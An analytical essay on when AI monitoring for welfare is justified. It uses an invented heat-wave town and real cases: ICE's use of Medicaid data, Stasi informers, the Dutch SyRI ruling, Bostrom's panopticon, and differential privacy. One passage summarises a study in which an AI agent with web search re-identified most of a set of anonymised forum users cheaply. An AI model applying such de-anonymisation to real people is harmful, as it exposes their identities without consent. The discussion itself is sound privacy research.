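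From at least 2013, ICE had a public policy of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. In June 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid began sharing the data with ICE for that purpose. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria found that ICE mainly wanted the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully. But it appeared to have unrestricted access to all information about all Medicaid patients, including citizens. The databases held records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

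Several federal statutes appear to permit this kind of sharing, and Chhabria did not find that it was always illegal. In August 2025 he blocked it for the 20 states then suing, because the agencies had abandoned a policy that patients relied on, apparently without considering the consequences. The agencies then gave a justification, and in December he accepted part of it. From 6 January 2026 ICE could receive six kinds of data: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*). In the suing states, which by then numbered 22, it could not receive health records or any data on citizens or lawful permanent residents. The court set no limits for the other 28 states (Bangor Daily News, 2026).

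Within weeks, Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data about millions of people. ICE passed the data to Palantir, an analytics company whose app ELITE shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. This became public only in July 2026, through a court filing that NPR covered in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir said it had purged the data. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, as Becker's reported in *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to negotiate protections for others in the country lawfully but temporarily.

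The transfer also creates a risk of false alarms. ELITE gives each address a "confidence score", according to Fortune (2026). If an address is out of date, armed agents may arrive at the home of someone they weren't looking for.

Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, tried to estimate how many people left or avoided the programme out of fear. They studied a group of adult enrollees in California who are mostly undocumented immigrants. This group grew to nearly 1.45 million by mid-2025, then lost about 70,000 people by December. Ong and colleagues divided the loss into parts:

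1. Enrolment among California's other Medicaid adults fell by 2.3% over the same months. If the immigrant group had followed that trend, it would have lost about 33,400 people, or 48% of the total.
2. ICE arrested about 18,400 adults in California in this period. At most 13,700 of the lost enrollees could have left the programme because of an arrest, which accounts for another 20%.
3. This leaves about 22,900 people, or 33%, whom neither the general trend nor arrests explain. Ong and colleagues regard this remainder as consistent with a chilling effect.

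The remainder is about 1.6% of the people enrolled in June. It could be too low, since the figure for arrests is a maximum. But it could also be much too high, because it includes any immigrants who left for other reasons. California's governor had proposed in May to freeze coverage for undocumented adults from 2026, and rising wages may have made some people ineligible. Among those aged 26 to 49, enrolment also fell slightly more for non-Latino members of the group (6.0%) than for Latino members (5.5%). This fits a general cause, such as the proposed freeze, at least as well as a fear of raids. Public Health Watch (2026) attributes the decline largely to a federal budget law and to state policy.

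Even if fear caused the whole remainder, the data transfer may have caused little of it. News of the transfer broke in June 2025, the month arrests rose sharply, so enrolment figures can't separate the effects of the two. Later figures will be even harder to interpret. Enrolment in Medicaid and the related children's programme fell by nearly 5.2 million across the United States between December 2024 and March 2026, according to ACA Signups' *CMS posts March 2026 enrollment report*, but that total covers all enrollees and has many causes. A new federal rule that took effect in September 2026 may also make immigrants more reluctant to use public benefits.

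Enrolment also understates the harm to people who need the programme too much to leave. In WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*, a mother with a severely disabled daughter says her family has no alternative to Medicaid and will have to take the risk. The harm also extends to immigrants' families. Ong and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of undocumented immigrants live with family members who are citizens or lawful residents, and frightened parents may not enrol children who are entitled to care.

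A planner can measure avoidance in the same units as the benefit, and so compare the two directly. In the invented town, electricity readings from the eight cooler districts help the agent find about 20 more people in danger. If news of the scheme stopped 21 other people in danger from calling a doctor who would have helped them, the readings would do more harm than good.

### Trust after the monitoring has ended

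The best evidence of long-term harm comes from East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, recruited large numbers of informers. Simply comparing places that had many informers with places that had few would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) therefore uses differences in the density of informers that arose from how the Stasi organised itself. It compares places on either side of internal borders, where that density changed but the people were probably similar. It also uses an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects the number of informers but should not otherwise affect later trust or income. This strategy would fail if the authorities that recruited more informers also governed differently.

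Lichter and colleagues found that places with more Stasi informers had persistently lower trust after German reunification, both between people and in institutions. These places also had lower incomes, less self-employment and higher unemployment. The researchers describe the economic effects as substantial and long-lasting.

This is much stronger evidence about causation than the Medicaid figures, but the Stasi is a poor model for an agent that monitors people to help them. Its informers could be friends or colleagues, so people had good reason to distrust one another. Software that reads electricity meters gives residents less reason to suspect their neighbours, though it may give them reason to distrust the town or the electricity company. The study is more relevant to schemes that ask neighbours, teachers or nurses to report on people.

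### Power that the holder may never use

An official who can tell which of 10,000 households has an undeclared lodger has some power over those households, even if she never mentions it. Incident reports can't measure this harm, because the power exists before anyone uses it. An auditor can instead ask which datasets the holder can combine, whom it can investigate without outside approval, and whether those people can find out and object.

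Internal ICE records that became public in October 2026 show that the agency collected tens of millions of voter records and investigated more than 120 nonprofit organisations, according to Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*. Many of its reports found nothing against the organisations. Even an investigation that ends without a charge can take up a charity's time and frighten its donors, and few charities could investigate ICE in return. By late May the agency had also opened 418 voter-fraud cases and had not referred 318 of them for prosecution. The documents don't show which cases, if any, came from analysing the voter records.

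### Does surveillance stop social progress?

Some critics think monitoring does the most harm to future generations. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a Schneier on Security essay that draws on a recent book by Penney, argues this from the history of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Both were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over several decades many people came to see them as acceptable, and the law changed only after that. For this to happen, some people had to break the law or defy convention so that others could see that no disaster followed. If AI systems detected every offence and punished it immediately, nobody could do this, and the essay concludes that social progress would become impossible.

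If monitoring leads people to give up an experiment in living, everyone who might have learned from it loses something, and most of them will never know. Ordinary measures omit this harm. It is also a reason why perfect enforcement of existing laws might be undesirable, even for people who support those laws.

But the evidence doesn't establish the conclusion. Penney's Wikipedia study concerns reading, and most of the reading continued. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an early version of the Stasi study, found fewer patents per person where there had been more informers, which might suggest less innovation. However, the abstract of the 2021 version doesn't mention patents, and patents are a poor measure of moral change. East Germans overthrew their government in 1989 while the Stasi was still watching, so even dense surveillance doesn't make change impossible. The essay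 anticipates this objection, arguing that older systems seem archaic beside AI, which can analyse everyone's messages without human staff. That may be true, but it also means that we can't test the conclusion directly against history.

The claim is more plausible for an agent that enforces rules than for one that only offers help. If the agent in the invented town never passes anything to the police or the housing office, residents have little reason to live more cautiously. But they would have to believe it never will, and Medicaid patients had also received a public assurance.

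### Putting a price on privacy

Economists try to express the loss of privacy in money so that planners can compare it with the benefits. They ask either what people would pay to avoid monitoring or what they would have to receive to accept it. Let $v(m,1)$ be a person's wellbeing with income $m$ and privacy, and $v(m,0)$ her wellbeing with the same income under monitoring. Her *willingness to pay*, $P$, and her *willingness to accept*, $A$, satisfy

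$$v(m-P,\,1)=v(m,\,0),\qquad v(m+A,\,0)=v(m,\,1).$$

In the first equation, monitoring is the default and she must pay to get out of it, whereas in the second, privacy belongs to her and the town must pay her to give it up.

The two amounts differ partly because she can pay no more than she has but can demand any amount. Suppose wellbeing is the logarithm of monthly income $m$, plus a constant $k$ if she has privacy. Then the most she would pay to avoid monitoring is $P=m(1-e^{-k})$, and the least she would accept to allow it is $A=m(e^{k}-1)$. With an income of 1,000 dollars and a mild dislike of monitoring ($k=0.1$), she would pay up to about 95 dollars or accept about 105. With an intense dislike ($k=1$), she would pay up to about 632 dollars but accept no less than about 1,718.

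In this model the gap is small when the loss of privacy is minor, so if a survey finds a large gap even for minor losses, income limits are unlikely to be the main reason. People may feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They may also refuse a low offer because they consider the offer itself improper, or give a figure almost at random because they don't know what anyone could do with the data.

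A *choice experiment* estimates a price from people's choices instead of asking for it directly. Researchers show people pairs of schemes that differ in features such as what the agent records, who receives the data and how large a discount residents get on their electricity bills. They then estimate how much each feature affects the choices. In a simple version, the appeal of a scheme is $\beta d-\gamma a$ plus a random term, where $d$ is the discount and $a$ is 1 if the scheme includes a microphone and 0 otherwise. The microphone's price is $\gamma/\beta$, the discount that just makes up for it. If $\beta=0.1$ per dollar and $\gamma=3$, that price is 30 dollars. The method can also price safeguards separately, such as earlier deletion. But an average price doesn't show whether some people would refuse the microphone at any discount, and people may choose differently when they have to live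 with the result.

Real choices are not always a better guide, since people may click "accept" without reading the terms. To explain why people who say they care about privacy often do little to protect it, Penney cites *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein.

The choice of method can decide the result. In the invented town, microphones in all 10,000 homes find about 14 more people in danger, or about one for every 700 homes. If the average resident would pay 5 dollars to keep the microphone out but would want 50 dollars to let it in, the privacy cost of finding one more person is either about 3,500 dollars or about 35,000. A town that reports only one of these figures has assumed who owns the privacy, which is a separate question from whether it should put a price on a right at all.

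None of these methods measures harm to people outside the transaction. A resident who accepts 50 dollars to have a microphone in her home also lets the agent record her visitors, who receive nothing. Her data may also help the agent make predictions about people who refused. In Togo, for example, survey answers from some phone subscribers made it possible to estimate the other subscribers' poverty from their phone records.

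Prices also omit harms that people can't foresee. Someone who joined Medicaid in 2014 could read that ICE would not use her data for immigration enforcement. If an economist had asked her then how much she valued keeping her address private, she would probably have named a small sum. Eleven years later, ICE could use that address to find her.

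## Deciding whether the monitoring is justified

After estimating the gains and harms, a town still has to decide what to do. It could add them up and choose the plan with the best total. It could start from its residents' right to privacy and demand a justification for each intrusion. Or it could let residents decide. In the hypothetical heat wave, all three approaches give reasons against the microphones, but they can lead to different decisions about the electricity readings.

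### Weighing gains against losses

People who favour weighing treat a loss of privacy as a harm like any other, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. To compare the two, they need a common unit. In the invented town, let the unit be the benefit of finding one person in danger, and suppose that reading one resident's electricity use does 0.003 units of harm. Monitoring 333 residents is then about as bad as missing one person in danger. A plan's score is $F - pN$, where $F$ is the number of people found, $N$ is the number of residents whose electricity use the agent reads, and $p$ is the harm per resident.

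| Plan (invented figures) | People found | Residents whose electricity is read | Score at a price of 0.003 | Score at a price of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic counts alone | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Counts, and readings in the two hot districts | 45.5 | 2,000 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Counts, and readings for everyone | 65.7 | 10,000 | 35.7 | 45.7 |

At 0.003 the town should read meters only in the hot districts, but at 0.002 it should read everyone's. The two plans are equally good when

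$$65.7-10{,}000\,p = 45.5-2{,}000\,p,$$

which gives a price of about 0.0025. So the choice depends on whether the town would monitor 400 more people to find one more in danger. Hardly anyone has a firm view on that, and estimates of what privacy is worth vary far too widely to settle it.

Some conclusions depend less on the exact privacy penalty. Taking meter readings in the hot districts scores higher than using clinic counts alone if the penalty per reading is below about 0.015, five times the town's figure. The microphones score badly at any plausible penalty. Even if a microphone carries the same 0.003 penalty as a meter reading, the plan with readings and audio for everyone scores only about 20, and most people would mind a microphone much more than a meter reading.

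Many people object that this method lets one person's gain cancel a loss to someone else who never agreed to the exchange. An average also hides who is harmed most. Suppose that 9,900 of the residents barely mind having their meters read, with a harm of 0.001 each, while the other 100 have something serious to fear from it, with a harm of 0.2 each. The average is still about 0.003, but those 100 people bear two-thirds of the total harm.

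Someone who defends weighing benefits against harms can reply that every decision involves this trade-off, including one made on principle. A town that reads meters only in the hot districts has decided that finding 20 more people isn't worth monitoring another 8,000, whether or not it did the calculation. Doing the calculation at least lets residents see the trade-off and dispute it. It can also account for unequal harm. In the example above, exempting those 100 residents would remove two-thirds of the harm while barely reducing the number of people found.

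### The right to privacy and the proportionality test

People who start from rights think the town must justify the monitoring to each person it watches, however large the total benefit appears. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right only in accordance with the law, and only if the interference is necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, such as protecting health or the country's economic wellbeing. Lawyers often assess necessity with a four-step *proportionality test*. In the invented town, the steps would go roughly as follows.

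1. The aim must be legitimate. Preventing deaths in a heat wave clearly qualifies. Finding undeclared lodgers is a different aim, and the town would have to justify it separately.
2. The method must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. With readings in the hot districts the agent finds 45.5 people instead of 15, so they pass if the visitors can do something for the people they find.
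3. The method must be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well. With clinic counts alone, the town could find as many people by making about 1,500 visits a day instead of 500. If neighbouring towns can lend it the staff, it doesn't need the hot-district readings. If they can't, it does.
4. The gain must be in fair balance with what the people watched will lose. The first 2,000 meters pass this step more easily than the other 8,000, which help far fewer people per home.

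The third step rules out less than it seems to. Even the microphones might pass it, because no source that intrudes less finds the same 80 people with 500 visits. The fourth step would then have to exclude them, and critics of the test say that this step is no different from weighing.

This is partly true, but the test still differs from adding up benefits and harms. The town has to pass every step, so a large benefit can't justify monitoring that has an illegitimate aim or that a less intrusive method could replace. The burden of proof is on the town. The last step also covers safeguards, such as whether people can find out that the agent has flagged them and challenge it. A Dutch court has shown that safeguards can decide a case without anyone calculating what privacy is worth.

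### The Dutch welfare-fraud case

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority could ask a minister to link their records on the people in an area. The software gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, and anyone whose total passed a cutoff became a potential hit. Analysts then checked these potential hits for errors. If a case still looked worth investigating, the minister could issue a "risk report" on that person and keep it for up to two years.

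The Hague District Court (2020) had to decide whether the law behind SyRI complied with Article 8. It accepted the law's aim, citing estimates of hundreds of millions of euros in fraud. It also applied a lenient test of suitability. The groups that brought the case argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court held that the state did not have to show in advance that the system was effective. Someone weighing the system's benefits against its harms would probably have asked first whether it worked.

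The law failed on fair balance, for several reasons that the court considered together:

- The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret. It told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but they had no means of checking this.
- The law permitted 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that they would exclude.
- Nobody had to tell people that the system had processed their data or produced a risk report on them. They could look in a register, but only if they thought to ask.
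- Each public body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary. No independent reviewer had to consider the combined effect of all the linked files before a project began.

The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The court declared the law not binding. But it did not forbid governments to link files or use risk profiles, so it might have accepted a more open system that used less data and had an independent review.

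SyRI was built to catch people and the invented agent is meant to help them, but in practice the two purposes can be hard to separate. The Hague District Court recounts that a Dutch project in 2005 used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. A welfare agent might use much the same data to notice that someone has stopped using water. A minister also described later neighbourhood fraud investigations as a way to offer care to people who avoid it.

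The invented town can avoid most of SyRI's faults. The Dutch state kept SyRI's indicators secret because people who knew them might change their behaviour to escape detection. In a heat wave, a resident who knows that a nurse may visit if the kettle goes unused can boil it to avoid the visit, but this does little harm to anyone else. The town can therefore publish its indicators, tell every household what data the agent reads, and have an outsider review the plan before it starts.

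### When watching is a duty

A test that considers only the people being monitored leaves out those who suffer from a lack of monitoring. In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued 17 guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance, and the first is that countries must carry it out. Without it they can't protect their populations or find out which groups are sickest. WHO cites the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, when countries lacked the capacity to track the disease, and illnesses caused by arsenic, lead and silica dust, which often go uncounted even in rich countries. People affected by a disease have sometimes campaigned against surveillance and just as often demanded to be counted.

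On this view, the town would also have to justify *not* looking for the 100 residents in danger. The obligation has conditions, and several of them apply to the invented agent.

Officials may collect names when they need them, for example to follow up a case or avoid counting someone twice. But needing names at one level doesn't justify sending them to every other level. A nurse following up a case needs an address, while the regional health office probably needs only a count. Once officials have the data, they have a duty to use them to improve people's health. The benefits should be proportional to the risk of harm, and in rare cases that risk may be too great for surveillance to be justified.

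WHO also warns against sharing identifiable data with agencies that are likely to act against individuals. Police, security services and agencies that allocate social benefits should usually get such data only after due legal process. The Medicaid patients whose addresses went to immigration agents would have a strong complaint under this principle. In the town, the housing office should therefore have no access to the meter readings, even if they would help it find lodgers.

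A government could use this duty as a pretext, and the guidelines acknowledge that HIV surveillance can become a tool of oppression where sex work is a crime. They also don't define a "disproportionate burden" for every country, so the town can't use them to decide whether to read 2,000 meters or 10,000. But they do make it harder to argue that a decision not to monitor people needs no justification.

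### Letting people decide for themselves

Requiring consent seems to avoid the whole problem, because each resident can decide how much her privacy matters to her, and the 100 with something serious to fear can refuse. Supporters of consent would add that a person's information is hers to share, so neither the town's calculation nor a court's weighing of interests should replace her decision.

In the invented town, reading meters only with consent keeps much of the benefit. Suppose half the residents of the two hot districts agree, and people in danger are as likely to agree as anyone else. The agent flags about 70 homes, 21 of them correctly. It can use its other 430 visits on people who refused, 3% of whom are in danger, and find about 13 more. That makes 34 in total, fewer than the 45.5 it would find by reading every meter in those districts, but more than twice the 15 it finds with clinic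 counts alone.

Asking for consent would work less well if the people in most danger were the least likely to reply. Someone already confused by the heat can't give meaningful consent, and a person who lives alone may never open the letter. WHO holds that consent isn't ethically required when surveillance needs complete data and the right protections are in place. It argues that everyone benefits from such surveillance and so has some obligation to contribute, and that the benefit can disappear if too many people opt out. This argument is more persuasive for a disease register, where missing cases can distort the data, than for the town, where the agent can still visit people who refuse.

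A choice also means little if refusing would do serious harm. The mother who kept her disabled daughter on Medicaid agreed to its terms only because she had no alternative. The consequence of refusing is milder in the invented town, where the agent now visits 43% of the residents who refuse and only 7% of those who agree. Even so, some people would let the agent read their meters just to stop the visits.

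Refusing to be monitored can also reveal something about a person. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) builds on an effect called *unraveling*, which it credits to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose drivers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an insurer treats everyone who keeps her score private as an average member of that group. At first this average is 50, so drivers above 50 reveal their scores to get a better price. The average among the rest is now 25, so drivers above 25 reveal theirs too. The average falls to 12.5, and so on, until only the very worst drivers have nothing to gain by revealing their scores. Everyone has acted voluntarily, but keeping a score private now suggests that it is low.

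The process stops early if disclosing a score takes trouble worth $c$ points. If everyone below some score $t$ stays silent, their average is $t/2$, so a driver at $t$ gains $t/2$ by disclosing. She is indifferent when this equals $c$, so $t=2c$. If the trouble is worth 10 points, drivers below 20 stay silent, and if it is worth 50 or more, nobody discloses. Disclosure achieves nothing if the insurer doesn't believe it.

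AI Frontiers argues that AI assistants could remove both obstacles. An assistant with access to most of its user's life could produce a believable character reference at almost no cost, first for employers and landlords and eventually for dates. Over 21 million American drivers already share driving data with insurers for discounts of up to 40%. No law requires Americans to have a credit score, but it is hard to rent a home or borrow money without one. Privacy laws restrict what others may take without permission but don't stop people from volunteering information.

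This is a forecast, and unraveling has so far happened mainly in narrow areas such as driving and credit. Its conclusion about the law also seems too pessimistic. A legislature may be unable to stop people from offering a reference, but it could forbid landlords to ask for one or act on it. Disclosure would then bring no reward, and the cascade wouldn't start. The invented town can apply the same principle by giving equal help to people who refuse and keeping the list of refusals from every other office. Otherwise a housing inspector who sees that a household declined may guess that it is hiding a lodger.

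### Does it matter if only a machine is watching?

Supporters of automated monitoring often say that software invades privacy less than a person would, or doesn't invade it at all. If the invented agent reads all 10,000 meters, it flags 565 homes, and no official sees the readings from the other 9,435. A clerk who read every record would see them all, and could gossip about a resident or think less of her, which software can't do.

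The Hague District Court's ruling on SyRI gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. SyRI also did not flag most of the people whose data it analysed, and the law required their data to be destroyed within four weeks of the analysis. The judges still held that these people needed some way to know whether the state had processed their data on proper grounds.

Several other harms don't depend on a human observer. In Baltimore, a software error sent armed police to a teenager. A resident who is afraid of being flagged will be careful about what she says, whether software or a clerk is listening. If the town keeps the readings, it can search them next year for something else. Automation may even increase the total intrusion, because software could listen to 10,000 kitchens and no town could afford enough staff to do that.

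So machine screening reduces the harm of being seen by other people, but the remaining harms depend on what the software can pass on. Proposals for *structured transparency* aim to limit this by building systems that reveal only the answer to an approved question. Such a system might tell the nurse which homes to visit without giving anyone a record of when each household sleeps. But it protects people only while someone reliable controls which questions the software may answer.

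### Could the risk of catastrophe justify watching everyone?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious case for monitoring. In his paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), he asks what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city using materials as common as glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no threat of punishment would stop them. Restricting the materials would be impractical, and censorship would fail once others rediscovered the method. The remaining option is to monitor people and catch attackers while they are still preparing.

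Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and an officer looks at the feed only if something seems suspicious. He calculates that if the tags cost about 140 dollars per person per year, supplying everyone would take less than 1% of the world's annual output. Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. He therefore suggests that states could in theory build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, although he concedes that even this could make oppression more likely.

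He says that his argument gives one reason for such monitoring, that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and that he has largely left the reasons against monitoring to others. He doesn't give an overall verdict.

The weighing method shows how much depends on unknown numbers. Suppose that wearing a tag costs each person a fraction $k$ of what losing her life would, and that the tags lower the chance of everyone dying by $r$. For a world of $N$ people the expected gain is $rN$ lives and the cost is $kN$, so the tags are worthwhile only if $r>k$, whatever the population. Now suppose the system also raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by $t$, which would cost each person a fraction $d$ of her life's value. The condition becomes

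$$r>k+td.$$

If the tag lowers the value of everyone's life by 1% and adds a 5% chance of a tyranny that would halve it, the tag is justified only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 3.5 percentage points, but nobody can estimate any of these quantities well.

The system would also need to be extraordinarily accurate, because attackers would be far rarer than the chatbot users at risk of suicide. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, a billion people include 1,000 of them. A system that caught 99% would miss ten, each of whom might destroy a city. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

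In a response also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is vulnerable. Others claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows this trend. He also worries that reasoning from extreme scenarios leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". A supporter of Bostrom could answer that the first clear evidence might be a ruined city, and that it would then be too late to start building a monitoring system. This is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it applies to any imagined disaster, so it can't show which ones deserve such an extreme response.

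A monitoring system kept on standby also passes to whoever governs next. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) raises this concern about US agencies. One agency already uses digital tools to search visa applicants' social media for "extremist" rhetoric, a term officials could define in many ways.

The proportionality test supports a narrower policy. A new weapon may at first require special skills or equipment, and Bostrom himself suggests that closer screening of people who work in the relevant laboratories could then reduce the risk. As long as such measures might be enough, it is hard to argue that watching everyone is necessary. His argument also supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, so it does not justify putting microphones in a town's kitchens during a heat wave.

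### Questions for an approver

Someone who has to approve or reject a monitoring agent can ask the following questions in order. They are ordered this way because the answers to the early ones can settle the decision before anyone has to estimate the value of privacy.

1. What will happen to a person after the agent finds her? If nobody can help her, there is no reason to look.
2. Who else could obtain the data, and could they use them against her? If the police or the housing office could get the readings without due legal process, the town should close that route or abandon the plan.
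3. How much could the town achieve with the least intrusive source and more staff? Each further source has to justify itself by what it adds.
4. Will people know what the agent observes about them, and can they challenge its conclusions? Has somebody independent reviewed all the data together?
5. Can people refuse without losing help or attracting suspicion? If the plan can't work with volunteers alone, the town should explain why.
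6. At what price of privacy would the decision change? In the invented town, the answer for the eight cooler districts is about 0.0025 of a person found. The approver should publish that figure and ask the residents with most to lose which side of it they are on.

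## Choosing the least intrusive way to observe

The same fact about a household can reach the invented town in several forms. The electricity company could send every reading it has. A device in the home could analyse the readings and send only a flag when something looks wrong. The device could also deliberately make some flags wrong, or send nothing and leave the resident to decide whether to call for help. These options reveal different amounts about each home and require residents to trust different people.

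The table lists the options roughly in order of intrusiveness. All of them use the clinic counts, and the last four also use electricity data from the two hot districts.

| What the town receives (invented figures) | What this protects against | Whom residents must still trust | People found with 500 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| District counts with random noise | Readers of the counts learning whether one person is in them | The clinics, and whoever adds the noise | 15 |
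| A call from the resident, if she responds to a warning on her own device | The town learning about her without her knowledge | Whoever writes and updates the device's software | About 30, if half of those warned respond |
| A flag that is sometimes wrong on purpose | Anyone being sure about one home | The same people | 29.5 |
| An exact flag | Anyone outside the home seeing the readings behind it | The same people, and the town | 45.5 |
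| All the readings | Nothing, apart from the rules the holders follow | The electricity company, the town and anyone who can get data from them | 45.5 |

In the second row, 139 homes get a warning. If half the residents respond, the town makes about 70 visits and finds 21 people in danger, then finds about 9 more with its other 430 visits. But someone already confused by the heat may ignore the warning, so probably fewer than half would respond.

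The methods in the last two rows find the same number of people because a visitor needs only an address. If the town never sees the readings, it can't easily find out why a flag was wrong or try a better rule on old data. Unless it needs to do one of these things, it has no good reason to collect the readings.

People still need to trust a monitoring system that processes data on their own devices. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension that records the web browsing of more than 1,000 volunteers for research. Before the extension sends anything, it checks the website against a list of rules. For a bank, it can send the site's name and leave out the page's title and contents. But the researchers' server supplies the rules, and on a site that has no rule, the extension records everything, including a copy of the page. Even under the strictest rule, it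 sends the position of each click. Volunteers can block this by switching on a private mode, which turns off after 15 minutes.

### Why removing names is not enough

Sending full records without names is simpler, but it often fails to protect privacy because the rest of the record can identify a person almost as well as a name would. Suppose a neighbour in the invented town knows four facts about a household, such as a weekend when it was away and a night when the lights stayed on. If each fact is true of one home in ten and the facts are unrelated, only about one home in 10,000 fits all four. The neighbour can pick out that household's record and read everything else in it.

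Records of where people go are similarly distinctive. A 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Making the places and times less precise gives little protection because daily movements differ so much from person to person, according to *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023).

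Naming the person behind a record is a separate step from singling the record out. For ordinary writing, this step used to take a skilled investigator hours, so few people had reason to fear it. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could do it. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, summarised what each had written, and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between 1 and 4 dollars.

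These users were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. The 67% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often careful people could be identified. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic, the AI company, had partly redacted before publishing. The agent seemed to identify 9 of 33 scientists and named two others who didn't fit, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. People who release records without names can no longer assume that identifying someone would take too much effort. A monitoring agent with web access could even identify someone by accident while researching a record that seemed concerning.

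An outsider may also learn something private without finding anyone's record. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024) cites studies in which the pattern of a person's phone use revealed their religion, politics or sexual orientation. Deleting those facts from a dataset doesn't help much if a model can infer them from the remaining data.

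### Differential privacy

Exact counts can also reveal private information. Suppose the count of heat cases in a small district rises from 5 to 6 on a day when a neighbour saw only one woman from that district enter the clinic. The neighbour now knows why she went. Adding random noise to the count would prevent this, and differential privacy gives a way to work out how much noise is enough.

Call two datasets *neighbours* if they are identical except that one of them includes one more person. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

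$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee. Seeing the result can multiply anyone's estimate of the odds that a given person is in the data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that a woman is among the heat cases, the published counts can raise this to at most 11% when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and at most 23% when $\varepsilon=1$. When $\varepsilon=10$, they could raise it above 99.9%.

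The usual way to protect a count is the *Laplace mechanism*. Let $\Delta$ be the most that one person can change the count. The mechanism adds a random number $z$ with density

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

This works because the true counts in two neighbouring datasets differ by at most $\Delta$. The probability density of any published value therefore differs between the two datasets by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b}$, which is $e^{\varepsilon}$. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\Delta/\varepsilon$.

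In the invented town, suppose each district's count equals the number of people in danger there, which is 30 in each of the two hot districts and 5 in each of the others. Clinics count each patient once, in one district, so $\Delta=1$ and a single $\varepsilon$ covers all ten counts. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the hot districts are still obvious.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the standard deviation is 14.1, and the agent starts to make mistakes. The chance that a given cold district gets a higher published count than a given hot one, when the true counts differ by $d$, is

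$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\varepsilon d}\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon d}{2}\Big).$$

For $d=25$ this is about 9%. There are eight cold districts, so one of them will quite often displace a hot one. If the agent splits its 500 visits between the two districts with the highest published counts, it finds between 11 and 12 people on average. It would find 15 with exact counts and 5 with no data, so even with this much noise, the published counts provide most of the benefit of exact ones.

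### Privacy losses add up

If the clinics publish new counts every day with fresh noise, the probabilities for each day multiply, so the exponents add:

$$e^{\varepsilon_1}\times e^{\varepsilon_2}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}.$$

This rule is called *basic composition*. In the worst case, the woman is in the counts on all ten days, and at $\varepsilon=1$ per day her total privacy loss is 10, which is enough to turn the neighbour's 10% suspicion into near certainty. If she appears on only one day, her loss is 1.

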